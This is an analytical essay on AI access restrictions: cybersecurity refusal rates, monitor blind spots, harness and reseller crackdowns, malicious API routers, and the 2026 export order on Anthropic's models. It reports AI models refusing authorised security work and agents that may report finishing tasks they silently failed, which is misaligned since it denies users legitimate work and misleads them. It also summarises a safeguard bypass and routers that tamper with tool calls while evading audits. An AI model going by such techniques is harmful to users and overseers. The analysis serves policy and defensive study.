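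Asking users to explain their requests may not help either. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 prompts from a competition in which students defended computer systems against professional attackers. All the work was authorised, but three older AI models refused 12.2 per cent of the prompts overall. They refused 21.8 per cent of the prompts that mentioned authorisation or the competition, and 11.6 per cent of the rest.

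When the researchers removed the claims of authorisation, refusals on the same tasks fell from 21.8 to 13.7 per cent. Some of that drop may have come from retrying refused prompts, since a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. But the claims clearly didn't make the models more willing to help. That is somewhat reasonable, because attackers make the same claims, as the operators of the 2025 spying campaign did.

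*A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends judging requests by their technical content because stated purposes are unreliable. This would make decisions more consistent, but a consultant and an intruder who sent the same request would still get the same answer. To treat them differently, a provider needs evidence from outside the conversation, such as an identity check or confirmation from the network's owner.

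Anthropic accepts more false alarms on its strongest models. It sets its classifiers to block some requests that it knows are probably harmless, and did so more widely for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The blocked requests also include some low-risk dual-use work. When Fable 5 launched, Anthropic blocked almost all biology queries and sent them to a less capable model. Its successor, Fable 5.1, had fewer false alarms than Fable 5 did at launch, according to Anthropic, but still more than Opus 5. In effect, Anthropic replaced a rule about purpose with a broader rule about subject matter, which is easier to enforce but excludes many legitimate users.

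### From test traffic to live harnesses

Agent harnesses often send far more text than a person typing into a chatbot. In Google's tests, one standard probe missed 10 per cent of attacks in short prompts but 88 per cent of those in very long prompts filled with code. A better design reduced the misses in long prompts to 3 per cent. Training the standard probe on long prompts also worked, but cost 22 times as much. Providers can probably overcome this problem, but a good score on short prompts is weak evidence that a monitor will work in a long coding session.

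If a router sends thousands of people's requests through one account without safety identifiers, Magnet would combine what all of them had obtained and could flag the account even if no individual user had collected enough to cause harm. Grouping similar requests regardless of account would reduce this problem, but the provider would need access to different customers' text, which zero data retention or a cloud company's rules may prevent. Grouping would still miss any part of the work sent to another provider.

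Magnet might suit customers who don't want the provider to keep their text, because it needs only a record of which components each account has obtained. That record could still reveal something sensitive, and, as with OpenAI's safety signals, a flag would be hard to check without the original text.

False alarms can also do more damage in a harness than in a chat. In a chat, a person can reword a refused question or do the task another way. Campbell and colleagues warn that an agent may fail without telling anyone, so a security agent could leave a system exposed while reporting that it had finished.

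The experiments on linked requests also measure only how well monitors recognise hacking, which is easier than recognising whether the system's owner agreed to it. In the 2026 study by Brown and colleagues, the monitor treated all competition-style exploit tasks as forbidden, although the researchers noted that they weren't recommending such a policy. An authorised tester doing the same work would therefore count as an attacker.

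A provider could test this more directly by hiring people to carry out both authorised audits and staged intrusions on purpose-built systems. The testers could work through the provider's own harness, an open one and a router, without the monitoring staff being warned. The provider could then compare detection and false-alarm rates across the three routes. The test would need both kinds of work, because a monitor that flagged every audit could still get a perfect score if it were tested only on intrusions.

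## What happens when providers restrict harnesses and resellers

Monitors are poor at identifying what a request is for, but a provider can usually tell what kind of account is paying for it, and often which program sent it. In 2026 Anthropic and Google used this information to restrict outside software.

### Anthropic and subscription logins

Anthropic sells Claude by the token through its API and through flat-rate subscriptions that cost up to $200 a month. By late 2025, many developers were using subscription logins in third-party harnesses such as OpenCode and OpenClaw, an agent that some users left running day and night. A $200 subscriber who did this could use between $1,000 and $5,800 worth of Claude at API prices, according to *Anthropic's Third-Party Claude Crackdown*, a developer's blog post.

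These tools sent each request with the user's login token and headers copied from Claude Code. Copying the headers takes little skill, because anyone who runs Claude Code can inspect what it sends. On 9 January 2026 Anthropic began checking whether requests with subscription tokens came from Claude Code, and rejected those that didn't. A server can check this by comparing other features of the request, such as its system prompt and list of tools, with those of the genuine program. Developers can imitate these features too, but they have to update their code whenever the provider changes them.

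Outside harnesses stopped working for subscribers overnight, with no warning from Anthropic. According to VentureBeat, Thariq Shihipar, who works on Claude Code, said the harnesses had caused faults and traffic patterns that Anthropic couldn't diagnose. When the harnesses failed, users often blamed Claude. Anthropic's abuse filters also banned some accounts by mistake, and the company had to reverse the bans.

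In mid-February, Anthropic changed its consumer terms to limit subscription logins to Claude Code and Claude.ai, a rule it had begun enforcing about six weeks earlier. In March it sent legal demands to OpenCode, whose developers removed support for Claude subscriptions. On 4 April it announced that subscriptions no longer covered any third-party tool, including OpenClaw, and offered subscribers a one-off credit of $100 or $200. Anthropic blamed the "outsized strain" that these tools put on its infrastructure, according to 字母榜's *Anthropic刚说免费送Agent额度，结果2小时后就反悔了* (2026). An estimated 135,000 copies of OpenClaw were running at the time, although some probably used other models or paid API access.

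Anthropic partly reversed itself in May. Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* reported that subscribers could use outside agents again, but only with a separate monthly credit. The credit was worth $20 to $200, depending on the plan, and subscribers would spend it at API prices. In mid-June Anthropic announced that the change had taken effect, then withdrew it two hours later and said it was looking for another way to let subscribers use agents.

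By July, people who used a Claude subscription in Pi, another harness, saw a warning that Anthropic would bill them per token on top of their plan, according to Invidious Musings' *[PSA] Anthropic's Method to Losing Goodwill in a Few Easy Steps* (2026). At least for Pi, Anthropic was now charging for subscription use in the harness instead of refusing it.

The latest change came in October, when Anthropic began giving Max subscribers $100 or $200 of API credit a month and Team plans up to $500, while the cheaper Pro plan gets none (Anthropic, *Monthly API credits for Max and Team plans*). The credit doesn't cover interactive use of Claude Code, but it works in any outside tool that accepts a Claude API key, according to 新智元's *Claude突然白送500刀* (2026).

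### Cost or competition

Many developers thought Anthropic was using the faults as an excuse. David Heinemeier Hansson, who created the web framework Ruby on Rails, accused the company of trying to force developers into Claude Code. Anthropic had a commercial reason to do so, since Claude Code's annualised revenue had reached $1 billion by December 2025. It had also cut off competitors before. In June 2025 it withdrew most of the Claude capacity it supplied to Windsurf, a coding editor, with less than a week's notice, and in August it revoked OpenAI's access to its API.

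Cost seems to explain the January block better than a desire to eliminate rival harnesses, because Anthropic never stopped outside tools from using paid API keys. OpenCode responded to the block by selling its own $200 plan, which reportedly sent requests through a business API. However, Anthropic's prices still favour Claude Code. The October credit buys up to $200 of Claude for use in OpenCode, while the same subscription may buy several times as much use in Claude Code. That difference would make it hard for a rival harness to compete, even if it were better.

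Whatever the motive, the rule restricted how users paid for access, not what they used it for. A subscriber whom Anthropic blocked on 9 January could enter an API key in OpenCode and resume the same task that day. In the network audit, the consultant and the intruder would both have paid more, and neither would have had to explain their purpose. Anthropic may even have ended up knowing less about users who moved to the API, because it can't reliably link their requests into sessions.

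The restriction may have done more to discourage resale. Huxiu reports that some resellers split one subscription among several people. If a $200 subscription yields between $1,000 and $5,800 of use, the reseller pays 3 to 20 per cent of the API price. It could charge the 5 to 30 per cent that Huxiu found on Chinese marketplaces and make a profit without stealing anything. Once Anthropic checks the software, the reseller also has to make every customer's requests look like Claude Code's. This is only a partial obstacle. The operator of the life-science platform described earlier was using Claude subscriptions under new identities several months after the January block.

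### Google's smaller penalty

In February 2026, Google acted against outside harnesses by restricting, without warning, the accounts of some subscribers to its most expensive AI plan who had used their logins in OpenClaw.

Google's penalties became a public controversy in November, when a developer posted a screenshot showing that Google had disabled an entire account, including Gmail. Other developers assumed that Antigravity, Google's coding agent, was the cause, and some said they were afraid to use their Gemini subscriptions. According to *Google Antigravity and Gemini Neon* (Copes, 2026), Google restored the account the next day. Google said its automated security checks had reacted to a trial subscription on a long-inactive account, and that Antigravity was not involved.

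The case is therefore poor evidence of how Google punishes breaches of Antigravity's rules, but it did lead Google to clarify them. Under terms announced on 1 December, a user who breaks the rules loses access to the coding tool but keeps the rest of their Google account (Sharma, 2026, *Google makes an important promise after account ban controversy*). Users can also appeal.

Google gave up a strong deterrent by doing this, because many people would find it much harder to replace fifteen years of email than a coding subscription. But automated checks make mistakes, and honest customers had started avoiding the product because they had so much to lose. The penalty also does little to deter someone using a new account.

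The new terms also let people run Antigravity from other software, provided they don't modify Antigravity itself. Google still bans tools that take the login token and use it elsewhere, services that pass on raw access to the model, and account pooling. This is a sensible compromise for monitoring, because users can choose their own interface while Google's harness still runs the agent. Google would then see roughly as much of the work as Anthropic does in Claude Code, but it still wouldn't be able to tell from that whether a network's owner had agreed to an audit.

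### What unofficial resellers deliver

People who can't get direct access or don't want to pay full price can turn to unofficial resellers. Two groups of researchers have tested what these resellers supply.

Zhang and colleagues bought access from three of the 17 shadow APIs they had identified. Between September and December 2025 they requested eight models from each, which gave them 24 cases to compare with the official versions. They used a fingerprinting program to identify the model behind each case. The program sends a set of questions and compares the answers with those of known models.

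In 11 of the 24 cases, the answers matched a different model from the one advertised. Four matched small open-weight models. For example, two resellers' "GPT-5" resembled GLM-4-9B, a Chinese model that is far cheaper to run. Three matched a different version of a DeepSeek model. The other four matched a larger or newer model from the same family, so not every mismatch involved a cheap substitute.

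The researchers checked the method on six services they had set up themselves, three of them honest and three dishonest. It wrongly flagged honest services 3 per cent of the time and missed substitutions 5 per cent of the time. At that rate, wrong flags would account for at most about one of the 11 failures.

A correct fingerprint didn't guarantee the full model either. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered about 84 per cent of a set of medical exam questions through the official API, but only about 37 per cent through each reseller, although the fingerprints matched. Zhang and colleagues suspect the resellers had reduced the model's reasoning to save money. A reseller's prices had no clear relationship with the accuracy of its answers.

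The resold models weren't consistently less restricted than the official ones. When the researchers used a common jailbreak on Gemini 2.5 Flash, the official version scored 0.90 for harmfulness and the resold versions about 0.67. One reseller's GPT-5-mini scored twice as high as the official one under another attack, but both scores were very low.

These results cover three services over four months, which the researchers chose partly for their popularity. Resellers can also change models from one day to the next. A fingerprint can't show who substituted the model, since a reseller may have bought its access from another dishonest seller. Still, the results suggest that counting a reseller's customers would overstate how many people reach a restricted model, because some who pay for GPT-5 get a model they could have downloaded for free.

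In the second study, *Your Agent Is Mine*, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested for theft and tampering by 28 paid routers from marketplaces such as Taobao and 400 free ones from public lists. *The Cost of Proxies* (2026) summarizes the main results.

| What the router did | Routers, out of 428 |
|---|---|
| Inserted malicious code into the model's tool calls | 9 (1 paid, 8 free) |
| Accessed Amazon cloud credentials that the researchers had planted | 17 |
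| Took cryptocurrency from the researchers' wallet | 1 |

Altered tool calls are dangerous because the harness carries them out. In the network audit, a malicious router could replace the address in a scanning command, so the consultant's laptop would scan a network the consultant had no permission to test. The provider's log would show the original command, because the router would change it after the reply left the provider's servers. If the network's owner complained, the provider's records would not match the consultant's.

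Nine routers is probably an undercount. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) points out that a router can wait for a particular keyword or number of requests before it interferes, so an auditor who sends a limited number of tests may see only normal behaviour. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) reports that two of the routers adapted their behaviour to avoid detection. But the researchers looked for routers on marketplaces and public lists, so the results may not apply to established companies such as OpenRouter.

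Liu and colleagues also built their own malicious router and used it to test defences that run on the user's machine. A filter that looked for unusual replies caught 89 per cent of simple attacks but only about half of those designed to avoid it, according to *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*. The researchers recommend that providers digitally sign their replies so that a harness can detect any change, but they found no major provider that did so. Signatures would also make the logs in the audit example more useful, because the consultant could prove which commands had come from the model.

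*The Proxy Knows Too Much* proposes running the router inside protected hardware, which the user's software would check before sending anything. This would keep the operator from reading or altering requests, but it could conflict with OpenAI's approval rule, because an operator who can't read the traffic can do little to investigate misuse.

Theft by routers also affects providers directly. A router that steals an API key can sell it or add it to a pool of accounts, so some customers who use unofficial resellers for cheap access may be supplying that market with their own keys.

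### Changing one setting

Someone who has lost access to one model can often keep using the same tool, because many harnesses support several providers. The user enters another key and chooses another model from a menu. With a router, they may not even need another key. Huxiu notes that OpenRouter offers more than 300 models through one interface, and that switching between models on such services takes users almost no effort.

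OpenAI took advantage of this after the January block by making agreements with OpenCode and other harnesses to let its subscribers use their plans there. A developer who had lost Claude in OpenCode could switch to OpenAI's models and keep the same tool. Developers also switch models inside Anthropic's own harness. The Information's *Developers Find Ways to Use Claude Code Without Anthropic Models* describes developers who run Claude Code on cheaper models, including OpenAI's.

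There are no public figures on how many users switched. Some developers who announced on social media that they were leaving may have stayed, and others may have left without saying so. But users can switch easily, which limits what a provider can achieve with a rule that its competitors don't share. The alternatives open to a refused user differ mainly in the quality of the model and in who can still see the user's work.

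| Where the user goes | What they give up | Who can see the requests |
|---|---|---|
| The same model through an unofficial reseller | Any assurance that it is the same model | The reseller, and the provider if the requests reach it |
| Another provider's proprietary model | Possibly very little | The new provider |
| An open-weight model on a hosting service | Some capability | The hosting company |
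| An open-weight model on their own machines | Some capability, and the cost of hardware | Nobody else |

Someone in the last row has escaped monitoring completely. A provider that refuses a suspicious user therefore loses its chance to learn what they are doing and warn possible victims. If the work isn't yet dangerous, an investigator might reasonably want to watch for a few more days. Waiting is much harder to justify once an intruder is inside someone's network.

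### How far behind the open models are

The further open-weight models lag behind proprietary ones, the more a user loses when a provider refuses them access. In late 2026, Sebastian Raschka, who writes about machine learning, estimated that the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best proprietary ones.

Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. A model can score close to the best models on general tests but be further behind at breaking into computers.

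Export officials have long had to decide whether a control is worth keeping when buyers can go elsewhere. Under American rules, an exporter can ask the Commerce Department for a finding of "foreign availability", meaning that a foreign source offers a comparable product in large enough quantities to make the American control ineffective. In 2015 the department made such a finding about a type of machine used to etch chips, because a Chinese company was making comparable equipment. The finding didn't settle whether to control more advanced machines, and in 2022 the United States introduced much broader restrictions on chip-making equipment for China.

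Open-weight models easily meet the test's requirement on quantity, since anyone can copy the files, although running a large model takes expensive hardware or a hosting service. Whether they match proprietary models in quality depends on the task. An open-weight model can probably scan a network for outdated software about as well as a proprietary one, so refusing that request would delay an intruder for little longer than it takes to switch models. It may be much worse at finding previously unknown flaws. A provider that applied the foreign availability test would relax its rules for the first task and keep them for the second, and it would have to review which tasks it restricts every few months as open models improved.

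A lead of a few months can still be worth protecting, because it gives defenders time to fix flaws. Suppose a new model can find 1,000 serious flaws in widely used software. The provider gives it to vetted defenders first, and each month they fix 10 per cent of the flaws that remain. If attackers get a comparable model after three months, 729 flaws are left (1,000 × 0.9^3). If they get one after six and a half months, about 504 are left. If the provider also restricts the next model at first, defenders get another head start.

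The benefit of the delay depends on how fast defenders fix flaws. If they fix only 2 per cent a month, about 877 flaws remain after six and a half months, and the delay has achieved little. Some hospital equipment and factory controllers rarely get updates. The provider also has to give defenders access while it keeps attackers out, because a rule that refuses both would stop defenders from using the extra time. An attacker who can wait will eventually get the same capability, and no provider will be able to refuse the request.

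The length of the lead can also change. Anthropic accuses Moonshot, a developer of open-weight models, of using false accounts to copy Claude's abilities. If copying helps open models catch up, a provider may protect its lead more by stopping large-scale copying than by refusing individual users. Resale makes copying harder to stop, since a laboratory's requests can arrive mixed with those of thousands of ordinary customers.

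## What happened when export controls were applied to model access

Providers set their own restrictions on harnesses and resellers, but in June 2026 the US government used export-control law to restrict who could use two of Anthropic's models. The order lasted 18 days and is the closest so far to a trial of export controls on a served model. It tested whether a provider could sort its users by nationality at short notice, not whether it could find out what they were using the model for.

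### The order of 12 June

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners for defensive security work. The government had tested Fable 5 before the release and approved it, according to a person close to the company cited in Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

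Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Their report reached the government. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* repeats an official's claim that the administration first tried and failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release.

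On the evening of Friday 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an is-informed letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell a single company that it needs a licence for specified transactions. This one required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Broadly, a foreign person is anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident, so the order covered foreigners living in the United States and some of Anthropic's staff.

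Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Anthropic switched both models off for everyone and left its other models running. It later explained that it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time".

### Why Anthropic couldn't sort its users

A request doesn't record the user's citizenship, and safety identifiers wouldn't have revealed it either. If the consultant in the network audit used an integrator's product, Anthropic would have had to ask the integrator, and the integrator would have had to ask the consultancy, which might have known from its employment records.

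Another law firm, Greenberg Traurig, warned its clients in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that the problem extended beyond direct logins to API calls, internal tools with a model built in, autonomous agents and systems that route prompts automatically. Some of this software adopts the newest model by default, so an American company with one Canadian programmer could have given a foreign person access to Fable 5 without anyone deciding to.

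Identity documents would have solved only part of this problem. Anthropic had been asking some users for government ID since April, but a foreign passport doesn't show whether its holder is a permanent resident of the United States, and an ordinary driving licence usually shows neither citizenship nor residence status.

The short deadline makes it hard to generalise from the failure. Banks record their customers' citizenship, and with a few months' notice Anthropic could have checked individual subscribers and required business customers to certify which of their staff were eligible. It would then have relied on those customers' honesty, as exporters do when they accept a signed end-user statement. The episode shows that a provider can't sort users in an evening by information it has never recorded, but a slower attempt might have worked.

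Anthropic could, however, withdraw the models completely. No harness, router or stolen key could get around that, because they all depended on the same servers. But the withdrawal also cut off every legitimate user. Legion LegalTech, an American company that was building Fable 5 into software for drafting and managing legal cases, employs developers in Canada, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*. The order would have barred those developers even if Anthropic had been able to tell exactly which users it covered, but the shutdown cut off Legion's American staff as well.

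A user's nationality is also a poor predictor of what they will use a model for. The order required a licence for a Canadian fixing their own employer's code but not for an American planning to break into a hospital's network. Even if Anthropic had managed to separate users by nationality, it would have known nothing more about what they were doing through an agent harness.

### Approved organisations instead of approved nationalities

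On 26 June Lutnick allowed some organisations to use Mythos 5 again. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide the model to the organisations listed in an annex, their foreign employees, or its own foreign employees. Fable 5 remained restricted, and Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time. Anthropic described the approved customers as American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

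This rule was much easier to enforce. Anthropic had to know whether an account belonged to a listed organisation, and it already dealt with its few Mythos customers individually. Because the exemption included foreign employees, the organisations didn't have to separate their staff by nationality. The government's arrangement was roughly the one OpenAI uses for its most restricted security models.

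OpenAI announced a similar arrangement on the same day. It had planned to release its GPT-5.6 models, including the flagship Sol, but at the government's request it gave access first to customers the government had cleared. According to *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026), OpenAI submitted names and officials gave feedback. About 20 organisations got access at first. The list was not public and organisations could not apply to join it, according to the law firm Steptoe.

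| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| What the government did | Imposed a licence requirement, with penalties | Made a request, which OpenAI accepted |
| When | Three days after release | Before general release |
| Who had access at first | Nobody | About 20 organisations |
| Who had access later | Listed organisations, for Mythos 5 only | A list that OpenAI expected to expand |
| End of the restriction | 30 June | July |

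OpenAI called this a short-term step and said such a process should not become the long-term default. It released the models publicly in July, after more testing by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI evaluation centre. Axios' *Scoop* described the release as approved by the administration. A White House official disputed that, saying companies needed no permission and the government had granted none. But Lutnick had posted that the government worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", as the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* noted.

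Starting with a short list of approved customers avoids the problem Anthropic faced on 12 June, because the provider never has to take a model away from people who already depend on it. But the GPT-5.6 preview was too short and too small to show how well such a list works. With 20 customers, OpenAI could call each one about a suspicious request, but it couldn't do that with all the customers of a large router. Neither company has reported whether anyone outside the approved organisations got access through them.

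### What Anthropic changed to get Fable 5 back

Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 remained available only to a limited set of organisations while Anthropic discussed wider access with the government.

According to Spencer Fane, Lutnick's letter recorded Anthropic's commitments to look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. The detailed terms are not public. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, but he set no criteria for doing so and offered no hearing or appeal.

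Anthropic also promised government evaluators earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, advance copies of its threat reports, and computing power for joint research. It trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time. When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 passes it to the less capable Opus 4.8.

The 99 per cent figure applies to one known technique, so it's weak evidence about new ones. The new classifier also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic says CAISI tested the safeguards from before and after the change and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If so, the new classifier may have helped end the dispute more than it improved security.

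The government first restricted who could use Fable 5, but ended with a filter on what the model would produce for any user. Neither measure is an end-use restriction. Anthropic's promise to report malicious activity comes closer, but Anthropic can report only the activity it recognises as malicious.

Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, saw the episode as part of a shift from controlling things to controlling their use. He pointed out that this shift makes providers gatekeepers who must monitor users and judge their intent, even though their commercial interests may conflict with the public's. June's order did not require providers to judge intent, the hardest part of that job, because it restricted access by nationality, which is difficult to check but is a matter of record.

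### The government's security case

Lutnick's stated reason was the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. The risk was plausible. Anthropic says Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 is the same underlying model, so only its safeguards kept the public from using those abilities. Amazon had just found a way around some of those safeguards, and a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude for spying the year before.

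An official who believed that Amazon's technique might lead to a broader one had a reason to act before writing a careful rule. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, defended the decision before a House committee in July. He said it rested on the government's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, not on a phone call (S&P Global, 2026). He declined to say whether Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House beforehand, as The Wall Street Journal had reported. In *The Anthropic episode*, Christakis (2026) accepted that the order might reflect a legitimate security concern or a disproportionate response, but rejected the idea that it was a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe.

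### The critics' case

The main objection was that everything the order withheld was available to attackers elsewhere. Anthropic tested other models on the vulnerabilities described in Amazon's report, and several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found them too. Every model it tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration of how to exploit one of them. Customers could also use Anthropic's older models and its competitors' models throughout.

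Anthropic had an interest in that result, but others agreed with it. More than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the restrictions. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* quotes a security researcher who reviewed the findings and thought the questions put to the model were ones defenders would normally ask.

These tests covered only what Amazon had found, so they couldn't rule out that someone would develop the technique into a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. Officials may have had evidence of that risk, but they haven't published any. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow technique. It also argued that if one narrow jailbreak justified a recall, no provider could release a new model, because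 every safeguard in the industry has similar weaknesses.

Anthropic has since begun drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a technique on how much more it lets an attacker do than existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily others could discover it. The first criterion would work much like the foreign availability test in export control. Based on Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's technique would have scored low.

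Other critics objected to the procedure. In a letter on 18 June, four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick what evidence he had, whether his department had judged other companies' models by the same standard, and whether he had followed the consultation process that the law sets out for new technology controls (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). Kessler later said that the State, Defense and Energy departments had not formally reviewed the order. He added that "is-informed" letters don't need such a review.

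Some people suspected the administration's motives because of its earlier dispute with Anthropic over military use. Steptoe quotes Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, who couldn't tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or reflected an extreme concern for national security. The limits on GPT-5.6 two weeks later make it less likely that a grudge fully explains the order, although OpenAI received a request rather than an order.

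Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argued more broadly that export controls can't stop frontier AI from spreading at all. That may be right over several years, but it's a weaker argument against a short delay, which could still give defenders time to fix flaws. However, the June order took Fable 5 and, for two weeks, Mythos 5 away from defenders too, so they lost much of the time the delay might have given them.

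### Is using a model remotely an export?

Lutnick cited two legal authorities. The first, a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before. The second, section 744.22 of the Export Administration Regulations, lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

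Before Lutnick's letter, the department had regularly sent is-informed letters to American sellers of chips and chip-making equipment, usually about particular customers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). Lutnick's letter covered every foreign person, although section 744.22 names specific countries.

A more basic difficulty is that nothing obviously leaves the country when a foreigner uses Claude. The model stays on the provider's servers, and the user gets text. The Bureau of Industry and Security advised in opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that this kind of remote use is generally not an export. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert by the law firm Wiley, explains that the opinions allowed a company to sell computing capacity over the internet,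 or let foreigners use software on an American server, as long as they couldn't download the software and received no code, licence key or controlled technology. Mayer Brown noted in June that the opinions were still on the Bureau's website.

For foreigners inside the United States, the department relied on the concept of a deemed export. If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person there, the law treats the release as an export to that person's home country. An engineer in California may therefore need a licence to show a Chinese colleague a controlled design.

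Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* gives reasons to doubt that answering a prompt counts as a release, since the user never sees the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), architecture or source code. In 2016 the Bureau explained that neither briefly seeing an item nor having potential access to technology is necessarily a release, because the technology itself may stay hidden.

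The government's best reply may be that access gradually gives away some of the technology if a laboratory can train its own model on millions of Claude's answers, a process called distillation. The essay compares this to ordinary software. The regulations exclude object code, the compiled form that computers run, from the deemed-export rule, even though a skilled programmer can sometimes reconstruct source code from it. If that possibility doesn't make object code a release, the possibility of distillation shouldn't make a prompt a release either.

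This is a good legal argument, but it doesn't resolve the security concern. The laboratories that Anthropic accuses of copying Claude probably would not have gone to so much trouble for something of no value. Congress or the Bureau could decide that large-scale distillation needs its own rule. Such a rule would depend on the volume and pattern of requests, which a provider can measure far better than users' nationality.

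Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, has suggested another theory, that the model's individual answers are the technology. If Claude gave a foreign user information needed to make a controlled item, that answer could be an export regardless of the model's own status. This theory would fit the law better, but Lutnick restricted the two models as a whole and did not identify any controlled item that their answers would help to make. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), he judged the government's legal authority plausible and the facts unclear.

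### A lawsuit and a bill

Legion sued the government on 23 June in the federal court in Washington. It asked the judge to cancel the order and signalled it would seek an injunction against enforcement, according to The Next Web (2026). Legion argued that no export classification covers access to a cloud-hosted model and that the order exceeded the department's powers. It also argued that the models and their answers are "informational materials", which one of the main sanctions laws protects from restriction.

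The government withdrew the order a week later, before the court had ruled, and no ruling appears to have followed. The withdrawal weakened the case, because courts generally don't decide disputes that are over. Legion could argue that the dispute is still live because Lutnick kept the right to restore the licence requirement.

The lack of a ruling probably helps the government. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know the Bureau has tools to limit the spread of their models if they ignore the voluntary process that President Trump set up on 2 June. Under that process, developers can give officials access to a new model up to 30 days before release. A company deciding whether to take part has to consider that it might lose in court, and that even if it won, the ruling could come months after it had lost its customers.

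Congress could settle the question by passing the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the Bureau regulate foreigners' use of controlled items over the internet or through cloud services. The bill has passed the House, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*, and was still pending at the end of June. Mayer Brown treats the bill as evidence that the Bureau lacks this power now. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, since legislators sometimes pass a law to remove doubt about a power an agency may already have.

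If the bill becomes law, an order like June's would be much easier to defend in court but no easier to carry out, because a provider would still have to find out who was behind each request.

### The November rule on rented chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security addressed remote access again in November 2026. Its interim rule, which took effect on 19 November, covers overseas data centres, where Chinese companies could rent the advanced chips they couldn't import. According to Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule, which was unusual.

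The rule restricts large-scale supply to companies from China, Macau and other countries under American arms embargoes. That includes any company whose ultimate parent is based there, so a Beijing firm can't avoid the rule by renting through a Singapore subsidiary. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure the Bureau uses to compare chips. An Nvidia H100 rates about 15,800 units, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. The rule counts linked data centres together, so an operator can't stay below the threshold by spreading the work across them.

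Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers the chips needs a licence if they know such a data centre will use them. Knowledge has the same broad meaning as in the catch-all rules. The requirement also covers later changes of use. If a data centre in Malaysia buys chips to serve local banks and then rents them to a Chinese AI laboratory, it may need a licence at that point. Data centres that were already serving such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get one.

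The rule has a stronger legal basis than the June order because it restricts the chip itself, and a chip in Malaysia has physically left the United States. The Bureau didn't have to argue that renting out the chip is an export. Wiley's alert concludes that the rule narrows the Bureau's earlier position on remote access without completely overturning it. Morrison Foerster warns, however, that the Bureau also made contestable claims about whether some past rentals were legal.

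The rule is also easier to apply than June's. A data centre has to find out where a corporate customer and its parent are based, which it can often do from company records, but it doesn't need to know the citizenship of every engineer who logs in. An American working for a Chinese company counts towards the threshold, while a Chinese national working for a British company doesn't. The Bureau of Industry and Security had already taken a similar approach in January, when it required licence applicants for some chip exports to list remote users in China, Russia and six other places, and those whose parent companies are based there.

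Purpose still matters because of the exemption for recommendation systems. A Chinese online shop can rent chips to suggest products, but it might use some of them to train a general AI model. A data centre operator that rents out whole machines normally doesn't read what its customers run on them, so it would know even less about the work than a model provider that receives every prompt. It might notice an unusual pattern of power use, but otherwise it would have to rely on the customer's declaration.

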